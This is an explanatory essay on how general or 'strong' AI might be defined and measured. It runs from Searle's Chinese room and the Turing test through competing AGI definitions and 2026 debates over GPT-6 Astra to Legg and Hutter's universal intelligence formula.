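# Measuring Strong AI: Scoring Machines on Open-Ended Problem Solving

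## What "strong AI" means and what it takes to measure it

A strong AI is a machine that can handle the full range of problems that people can. Most researchers now call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Narrow AI, such as a pocket calculator or a chess program, performs well only on one task or a small family of tasks. Machines have become much more general in the past few years, and many people have tried to measure their progress with a score, a percentage or a level, but none of these measures is generally accepted.

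That gap became conspicuous in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) says that machines met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lack faculties that other definitions require.

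### Searle's strong AI and the other one

In its older sense, "strong AI" is a claim about whether a computer can have a mind, not about how well it performs. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to distinguish this claim from weak AI, the view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things, and that its program also explains how people understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI but argued that strong AI is false, and philosophers still dispute his argument.

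Searle's main target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so, because it held general information about restaurants. Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols purely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are the restaurant information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it understands nothing either. He meant this argument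 to apply to every program, including ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program of the 1960s.

When Searle presented this argument to researchers, some answered that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does understand Chinese. Searle responded by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still has no idea that the story is about hamburgers.

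Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so no score computed from answers could distinguish the room from a native speaker. On his view, a machine could get full marks on every test ever written and still have no mind.

The later meaning is about performance. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, used "strong AI" for a machine with broad human-level ability and contrasted it with "narrow AI". *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) also uses the word "strong" when discussing broadly intelligent machines. The proposed scores and levels are meant to measure this general ability, and from here on "strong AI" refers to it unless Searle is named.

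### How the name AGI arose

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which Gubrud wrote out of worry that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an arms race. He used the term for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples were organising and running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be "conscious", which sets aside Searle's question, because he cared about whether the machine could replace the person.

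Few people noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term spread through a book that AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a few years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for a better title than the provisional "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates this to around 2002, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001.

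Goertzel and Pennachin disliked Kurzweil's term "strong AI" for two reasons. It implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed needlessly rude to the people who had built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Searle had also already given the term a different meaning. Goertzel was not especially fond of the replacement, "artificial general intelligence", either. He thinks "general" is misleading because every real system will be better at some kinds of problems than others, and he thinks nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

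The meaning of AGI has since drifted. Many people now use it for a machine far beyond human ability, or a conscious one, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general despite being barely articulate. Official vocabulary has also shifted, which adds to the confusion. According to Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026), an executive order of September 2026 told US federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

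### Open-ended problems

The choice of problems matters when measuring general ability, and some problems people face are far easier to mark than others. For example, a multiple-choice question might ask which gas green plants absorb to make sugar and offer four options. The question writer sets the correct answer before anyone takes the test, so a machine can mark responses and two markers will never disagree. Someone guessing at random will get it right a quarter of the time.

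A problem is open-ended if nobody has fixed it in advance, or if it has many acceptable solutions and no answer key. "Plan and run a small business" is an example. The instruction doesn't specify what to sell, and the problem changes as the owner works on it, because a supplier fails or a rival opens nearby. Part of the job is noticing which problem has become the most urgent. Two owners can make opposite choices and both do well, while a third can make sensible choices throughout and still go bankrupt in a recession. Possible measures of success include profit, whether the shop still exists in five years, and whether the staff would work there again.

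A problem can be hard without being open-ended. A chess problem can defeat nearly everyone and still have a single move that mates. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) includes both a question with a checkable answer and an open-ended one among the sample questions for his test. The first asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the second asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. The witness in his example declines to write the sonnet and gives the sum as 105621, which any reader can show is wrong by a hundred. If the witness had written the sonnet, no calculation could have settled how good it was.

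Test builders notice this difference and tend to avoid dealing with it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) aims for a scale that compares any AI system with humanity as a whole. The paper uses only text questions with unambiguous answer keys and converts partial credit to right or wrong. These choices were reasonable, but they excluded most of what running a business involves. Burnell and colleagues face the same obstacle with creativity, which they think may be impossible to measure objectively because the quality of a truly novel product is largely a matter of opinion.

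### Turning a concept into a measurement

To operationalise a concept is to turn it into a procedure whose result anyone can check. The idea owes much to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down there, so it was unclear what a statement about the pressure even meant. Bridgman concluded that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces in detail. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light to the moon are strictly two concepts, which may share a name only because they give the same numbers wherever both methods work.

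Philosophers and psychologists now regard the strict doctrine as extreme. If intelligence is defined as whatever a given test measures, nobody can ever complain that the test measures it badly. The more modest practice that remains is to state exactly how you got the number and to keep asking whether it tracks the thing you care about.

Scientists succeeded in making temperature measurable. People knew that some things are hotter than others long before anyone could say by how much. The earliest instruments, called thermoscopes, had liquid that moved in a tube when the air grew warmer, but they couldn't show how much warmer it was. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, following the philosopher Hasok Chang, explains that to get from there to a thermometer, scientists had to decide what could count as a fixed point, how to compare different instruments, and how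 to extend the scale to places where familiar thermometers no longer worked. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at the coast, so its boiling point can serve as a fixed point only if the air pressure is specified. Two thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at freezing and boiling but disagree in between.

Intelligence has nothing like this yet, and each of the three decisions shows why.

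As a reference point for measuring AI, "human level" depends on which people are tested. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and propose using the whole world population instead. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Both references are reasonable, but on tasks that resemble schoolwork, the same system will look stronger compared with the world population than with the more educated sample.

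In 1923 the psychologist Boring observed, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, that if you give a large group one intelligence test and then another, the differences between individuals come out approximately, although not exactly, the same. Good thermoscopes agree with each other in roughly this way. The pattern doesn't hold for machines. You can't judge how well a calculator converses from its arithmetic, and even today's most general systems have jagged profiles, scoring very high on some abilities and very low on others.

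Extending the scale is the hardest part. Lippmann (1922), a journalist, warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that because intelligence tests give numbers, people easily mistake them for something like a foot rule. Length, he wrote, is a quality that people have learned to isolate whether they find it in an army of soldiers, a heap of bricks or a collection of chlorine molecules. Nobody had isolated intelligence in that way, even among soldiers. Extending a test from people to machines is a bigger step than any he was considering, and it could fail as Bridgman's gauges did. Psychologists still dispute whether mental attributes can be measured as real quantities or only compared as more and less. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, approaches this debate through the history of temperature.

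This need not be permanent. Romero and colleagues point out that the metre too rests on consensus, and they see no objection in principle to building scales for mental abilities the same way. In their version, the difficulty of a problem is

$$L = -\log_B(p),$$

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would solve it and *B* is the base of the scale. With *B* = 10, a problem that one person in ten can solve sits at level 1 and a problem that one in a thousand can solve sits at level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups who did sit the tests. It is a clever way round the missing data, but it means that the ruler depends partly on a machine of the kind it is meant to measure. For the field as a whole, *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is probably right that evaluations are multiplying without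 a coherent theory underneath them.

### Turing changes the question

In 1950, Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game to avoid defining its terms. He argued that if ordinary usage settles what "think" means, the question should be answered by an opinion poll, which is absurd. In the game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, Turing restates the contest as one between a machine and a man. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

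Turing's imitation game operationalises the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". It replaces that question with one that a few people with a teleprinter can settle by counting how often the interrogator guesses wrong. The game also suits a test of *general* ability, because the interrogator may ask about almost anything, including sonnets.

Turing admitted that opinions would differ on whether the swap was fair, and they have. He himself raised what he called a very strong objection, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so lose the game. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play well. A pass was therefore supposed to be much stronger evidence than a failure. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson wanted a machine to write a sonnet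 because of emotions it had felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either, and that we assume they do out of politeness. Searle, in his Chinese room argument, refuses to extend that assumption to programs. Legg and Veness object that the test seems to avoid the problem of defining intelligence. That seems fair, though Turing avoided it on purpose. As a result, the game measures how well a machine imitates a person for five minutes, and someone still has to argue from there to general ability.

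### The work in order

Anyone who wants a better number than Turing's has six jobs to do. The business example helps to show what each involves.

1. Define the thing. Strong AI might mean matching a typical adult, matching experts, or learning unfamiliar skills quickly, and these lead to different tests.
2. Choose the problems. One shop is too few, since a system might be good only at shops. Burnell and colleagues want a broad set kept private, because a system that has already met the solutions in its training data proves little by repeating them.
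3. Score the answers. For the multiple-choice question this takes no thought. For the business, someone must decide whether profit, survival or an expert's opinion counts, and over how long.
4. Combine the scores into a scale. An average lets superb arithmetic hide hopeless management, while a rule that takes the worst score lets one odd weakness sink everything.
5. Place real systems on it, under stated conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, the AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software around the model and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.
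6. Check that the result means what its name suggests. The same system can give wildly different results when it repeats a long task, and a test named after reasoning may reward something else. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, itself warns that a near-perfect score there is no proof of AGI.

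## Choosing a definition of general intelligence

Anyone who wants to test a machine for general intelligence must first define it, and no experiment can settle which definition to use. Suppose a model beats most adults at law, physics and essay writing but forgets each day what it learned the day before. Two people who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the model is generally intelligent if only one of them thinks lasting memory is part of intelligence.

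Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that more evidence about what machines can do won't end this kind of disagreement. The paper draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested concepts" in politics, art and morality. The words for these concepts both describe a thing and praise it, so people who know all the facts still dispute where they apply. "Intelligence" works much the same way, although Aguilera Briones leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions. People who call a machine intelligent are giving it credit, and what they give credit for depends on what they value.

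A definition of general intelligence should suit its purpose. A forecaster of job losses needs one that tracks trends in work. A regulator who wants early warning may accept some false alarms. A court that must decide whether a contract's "AGI" clause has taken effect needs a definition that independent experts would apply the same way.

### Which tasks belong in the test

Most schools of AI research test systems on tasks, so a tester's choice of tasks is the clearest sign of how they define general intelligence. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang (2022) sorts these choices into four groups.

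One definition treats intelligence as the ability to do a task that only an intelligent being could do, so a tester needs only that task. Early AI researchers thought that proving theorems, playing games and conversing were such tasks, and Turing's imitation game relies on the same definition. The test fails if a narrow system can do the task, as happened with chess. Conversation is a better candidate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language may be "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. Some people who lose language through brain damage can still do maths, play chess and compose music, but Agüera y Arcas thinks language models differ because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separate.

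A tester can define intelligence as a collection of abilities and measure it by how well a system does on a sample of tasks covering them all. Wang links this view to the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have several distinct intelligences, and to proposals to add up scores across tasks, as judges do for all-round athletes. The definition of AGI as matching a well-educated adult across the main human mental abilities takes the same approach. The tester has to justify the list of abilities and the weight each one gets.

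One definition of general intelligence is average success over every problem in some enormous class. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter take this approach in their formula for universal intelligence, as does José Hernández-Orallo in much of his work. A tester who uses every problem can't pick convenient ones, but nobody can run the whole test.

Finally, a tester can define intelligence as how well a system learns any task, whatever skills it already has. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, and Wang hold versions of this view. To measure this, the tester has to know what the system could do beforehand and watch how it changes.

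Wang calls a system's score at time *t*, *S(t)*, its "skill", and reserves "intelligence" for something closer to *S′(t)*, the rate at which the score is rising. Suppose one program scores 90 out of 100 on some puzzles today and 90 again after a month of practice, while another goes from 20 to 60. A static test, which takes a single score, ranks the first program higher on either day. A dynamic test, which takes the rate, ranks the second higher because it gained 40 points in the month and the first gained none. Among people, skill and intelligence roughly go together, because people start life with similar abilities and an adult's score therefore reflects how quickly that adult learned. A machine can start with any score. A program may score highly on its first day because someone wrote the answers into it, and it may never improve.

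In OpenAI's Charter, AGI means systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". In Wang's scheme this is a many-task definition, with the tasks determined by the labour market. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates its two requirements, which are that the system can do many kinds of work and that it can do so without a person directing every step. The definition is attractive because society already cares about employment and measures it. However, as Aguilera Briones points out, economic value is not a mental ability. A company may replace workers with a machine because it is cheap. A machine may also match people at things nobody pays for, such as comforting a friend, which this definition would count only as paid work like therapy.

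### One claim, six verdicts

Aguilera Briones shows how much the choice of definition matters by evaluating one claim from six positions. The claim, a composite of arguments from 2023 to 2025, is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Definition | What it counts | Verdict on the systems of 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at cognitive tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
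| Economic | Doing most valuable work better than people | Undecided without evidence that machines broadly replace workers |
| Levels of AGI | Position on a grid of breadth and skill | "Emerging", below "Competent" |
| Human mental abilities | Matching a well-educated adult on every broad ability | No, with serious deficits such as long-term memory storage |
| Skill learning | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | No, with a best 2025 competition score of 24 percent on puzzles people find easy |
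| Deflationary | Nothing, because no shared definition is possible or desirable | Declines to answer |

The claim sounds stronger than it is because it mixes two definitions. The mental-abilities definition also compares machines to a well-educated adult, but it requires a machine to match that person across the whole profile of abilities. The claim requires only many separate successes, which a system with glaring gaps can achieve.

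Aguilera Briones also graded the definitions on whether experts could agree on a result, whether breadth is built in, whether the role of autonomy is clear, whether the comparison is precise, and whether the rule stays comparable over time. The performance definition, the only one that allows a yes answer, got the lowest grade on four of the five. One person did all the grading, so the exact grades are only an informed opinion. Even without them, the definition's weakness is easy to see, since people claiming that a system meets it can pick the tasks after they know what the system does well.

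The conclusion about skill learning went out of date fastest. The 24 percent score came from ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the benchmark's interactive successor, the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize doesn't take such scores as proof of AGI because the puzzles are closed and deterministic and lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. The conclusion about economic work has changed less. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3 percent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on automating multi-step workflows. Those are big achievements, but we can't tell from either score whether Astra outperforms the people who do most paid work.

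Experts split over Astra in the same way, and they can do so without disputing any of its scores. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* counts it as AGI. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester's analysts judged it by learning, collaboration and tool-building, while the AGI Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show AGI. One of the standards in the AGI Society's comparison is a list of ten tasks by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence.

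### Human-level compared with whom?

Many definitions use people as the standard, but Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that this standard is undefined. People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks to compare them on, no agreed way to combine their abilities, and no fixed allowance of time or money. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that human intelligence is distinctive because people copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. If he is right, human intelligence belongs to a "collective brain", so a lone adult without books or colleagues represents it poorly, and it is odd to compare that adult with a model trained on a vast store of human writing.

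The objection holds against the phrase "human-level" alone, but a tester can answer it by specifying the people and the test conditions. Anyone could recruit people again for a comparator such as "the median of 200 adults from one country, each working alone for an hour with a calculator". ARC Prize's claim about the median tested human and the number of actions is precise in this way. The tester still can't find a single correct comparator, because each choice of people sets a different threshold.

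### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, show that no learner beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. A tester therefore can't avoid reference to people by defining a general system as one that learns well on every kind of problem.

For example, suppose two forecasters see the weather on two days and must predict the third. Each day is either dry or wet, so there are eight possible sequences. One forecaster always predicts the same weather as the day before, and the other always predicts the opposite.

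| Three days | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday | Weight in a settled climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry, dry, dry | right | wrong | 35% |
| dry, dry, wet | wrong | right | 5% |
| dry, wet, dry | wrong | right | 5% |
| dry, wet, wet | right | wrong | 5% |
| wet, dry, dry | right | wrong | 5% |
| wet, dry, wet | wrong | right | 5% |
| wet, wet, dry | wrong | right | 5% |
| wet, wet, wet | right | wrong | 35% |

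If the eight sequences count equally, each forecaster is right four times out of eight. No method can do better. For any first two days, one sequence continues dry and one continues wet, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them. In a settled climate, where long dry and wet spells are common, the first forecaster is right 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent.

Majumdar writes the general version as a weighted average. Leaving out the limit on time and computing that Majumdar also requires,

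$$G_\mu(A) = \sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau)\,\Pi(\tau, A),$$

where *Π(τ, A)* is system *A*'s score on problem *τ* and *μ(τ)* is the weight of that problem. Change the weights and the ranking of systems can change with them.

The weights can also determine whether a system passes. If the threshold is success on 95 percent of tasks and a system succeeds on 99 percent, moving 5 percent of the weight onto a task it fails lowers its success rate to 0.95 × 99, or about 94 percent. Majumdar overstates the result by saying that arbitrarily small shifts can do this, because a system four points above the threshold still passes after any shift of less than four points.

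The theorems therefore don't rule out general intelligence. They show that nobody can define it without weighting problems, and an equal weighting is a poor choice. If all eight weather sequences were equally likely, yesterday's weather would be no help in predicting tomorrow's, and people couldn't learn to forecast either. Real problems have patterns, and one system may well beat another on nearly every problem people face. But every test has a weighting, even if nobody chose it. If 600 of a test's 1,000 questions are about programming, a system's total score mostly measures programming.

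### Humans as specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general either. Evolution adapted humans to survive in the physical world, and they feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, yet ordinary computer programs beat him easily. On this view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

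Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already replied that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. Their argument is the stronger one here, because a tester examines actual people and machines, which have such limits. But it does little to undermine a definition of AGI as the ability to handle the full range of problems that people can, because that range is very wide and a machine can cover it without being universal.

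Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI, which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that are beyond people. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. The emphasis on learning is sensible and agrees with Wang's, but the measure still needs a list of things to learn. They criticise OpenAI's definition because testers would have to check an ever-growing set of tasks, and SAI has the same problem. They limit the tasks to those with "utility" but don't define utility, so the question of how to weight the tasks remains. It is also strange to give up on generality and then aim for a system that can learn to surpass humans at *any* human task.

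They also predict that specialists will win, since a system that must both predict protein structures and fold laundry has less capacity for each. This can be true for a fixed budget, and DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold is a good example. But they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and also learned unfamiliar games efficiently. A specialist might do either job more cheaply, but one system has now done well at both.

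### The case that AGI is already here

The strongest case in 2026 that machines already have general intelligence came from the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, in *Nature* in February. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* sets out their argument. The four start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They say it has no exact threshold, but people clearly meet it and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. We judge other people's intelligence by their conversation, behaviour and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive. Chen and his coauthors think we should judge machines the same way.

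Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the three tiers of evidence they use. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which they don't require of a machine because few humans achieve them. They judged that frontier language models had met the first two tiers.

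A candidate for the superhuman tier appeared in September. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with another's work. A claim that "AI" is general can draw on the best results from any system, but a claim that Astra is general has to rest on what Astra itself did.

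Chen and his coauthors answer several objections to calling language models intelligent. Models don't form their own goals, but neither would an Oracle of Delphi that accurately answered any question. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Models make things up, but people have false memories too.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Searle used the Chinese room, in which a man produces perfect Chinese answers without understanding them, to argue against inferring understanding from behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued against a similar inference with an even simpler machine. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next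 line. It would do as well in the imitation game as its programmers could, although it only looks up stored replies.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin used the lookup table to argue against Chen and his coauthors in the comments at Daily Nous. He thinks that how an answer was produced is legitimate evidence, and that using it isn't biased against machines. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that many people are making convincing imitations. Vannacci similarly argues in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* that not knowing the details of human thought doesn't make us equally ignorant about systems we built.

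Block's machine shows that intelligence can't *mean* good answers. But good answers are still fairly good evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build the machine. If the judge makes only twenty remarks, each chosen from a thousand options, there are 10^60 possible conversations, and the Earth has only about 10^50 atoms. Anything small enough to exist that answers freely chosen questions well must work out most of its answers. Maudlin replies that language models prove that an unintelligent system can be of practical size, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

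A smaller lookup table is a practical risk for testers, since a system may have been trained on the questions. Testers can detect this by asking new ones. Tests of learning would also expose an ordinary answer key, but not Block's full table, which includes conversations in which the judge teaches it something. Researchers can also examine a model's internals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how interpretability techniques add evidence about what a model represents and how it computes its answers. Even builders who know how they trained a model need these techniques to find out what it learned.

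None of this refutes Searle, because someone who thinks understanding takes more than the right program will say the same about any mechanism researchers find. Goldfeder and colleagues set his view aside because it offers no test that could count against it. Researchers who measure performance can also set it aside, as long as nobody reports the score as proof of a mind.

### Skill and learning in the 2026 models

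Better objections to Chen and his coauthors concern what their definition covers. At Daily Nous, Daniel Story noticed that they define AGI by what humans can do and then dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and criticises their question more than their argument. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and human reasoning, points out in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that some systems excel at advanced mathematics yet sometimes fail at elementary-school problems, or answer a question correctly in one wording and struggle with it in another. This is a fair complaint about reliability, but people also have lapses, and Chen and his coauthors never required perfection.

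The best answer concerns learning. Critics say that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and his coauthors reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who needed one year. The two are equally good at chess, but a club that wanted someone to learn Go by next spring would ask the one who needed a year. The two players have the same *S* and, as far as anyone can tell, different *S′*. The reply works only if general intelligence is a stock of skills, which Wang and Chollet deny. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason much better.

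Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 meet part of this challenge, because it worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people tested. But the move count doesn't include what Astra learned in training. Forrester's analysts call Astra AGI but concede that the learning they observed was confined to a single session.

If general intelligence means doing most of the mental work that people can do through text and a computer, Chen and his coauthors were probably right in February, and the case was stronger by autumn. If it means picking up new skills from little experience and keeping them, as a new employee does, the evidence doesn't establish that Astra has it.

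## Scoring a system on every possible problem

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for universal intelligence scores a system on every problem a computer could generate. Researchers have built runnable approximations of it, and one group used such a test to score people and a simple learning program on the same scale.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) reduced dozens of published definitions of intelligence to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment and gets back an observation and a reward, a number showing how well it is doing. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain a task in words to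 every possible agent, much as animal trainers use treats with dogs.

One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. Before each toss the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess wins both coins. The actions are 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins have a strong bias, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. Missing rewards before then lowers the total, so a fast learner scores higher than a slow one.

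An agent's result in one environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the result is finite and they don't have to decide how far ahead an agent should plan. The usual alternative, shrinking each future reward by a fixed percentage per step, builds in a planning horizon, and a horizon that suits tic-tac-toe is too short for chess.

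Their list contains every environment that meets this condition and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Games of chance qualify, since a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss without being able to predict the result.

### Weighting by simplicity

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and the no-free-lunch theorems suggest that equal weights would be a bad idea anyway. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight than complicated ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to follow. The rule 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for preferring simple rules.

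To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself. The complexity *K(μ)* of an environment *μ* is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is then

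$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where *E* is the set of all the environments and *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*. This is a weighted average of the kind described earlier, with the weights fixed by program length.

Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. A world with intricate rules is complex but easy if the agent gets the full reward whatever it does.

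Legg and Hutter compared some imaginary agents to check that the formula ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly almost everywhere. One that keeps a table of which actions have paid off does better, one that also remembers its previous action does better still, and one that looks two steps ahead does best. Deep Blue, the chess computer, ranks below the agent with the simple table because it excels only at chess, an environment with very little weight. Even if chess could be described in 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, its weight would be less than 10⁻³⁰.

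Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or compute the formula, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every input.

Legg and Hutter think a definition can be useful even if it can't be computed. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, but nobody can test for every regularity, so statisticians run a finite set of checks. If those checks were the definition, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter argue that researchers should likewise keep the ideal definition of intelligence and improve the tests. This is a good argument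 for an uncomputable definition, provided it is the right one.

### What three small environments show

To see how the formula behaves, suppose that only three environments exist. In the button game, the agent earns a reward for pressing the left button. In the alternation game, it earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the slide game, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. Perfect play earns 1 in each game.

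Suppose the button, alternation and slide games have complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 2⁻² = 0.25, 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031. A generalist that earns 0.5 in every game scores 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.031), or 0.203. A specialist that plays the button game perfectly and earns nothing elsewhere scores 0.25.

The specialist scores highest because the button game carries more than 60 percent of the total weight. That is an awkward result for a measure of general ability. Deep Blue scores low both because it is narrow and because chess is complicated, and a system that does only one very simple thing can score much higher. With infinitely many environments, no single game need dominate this much, but Legg and Hutter note that short programs still contribute by far the most to the sum.

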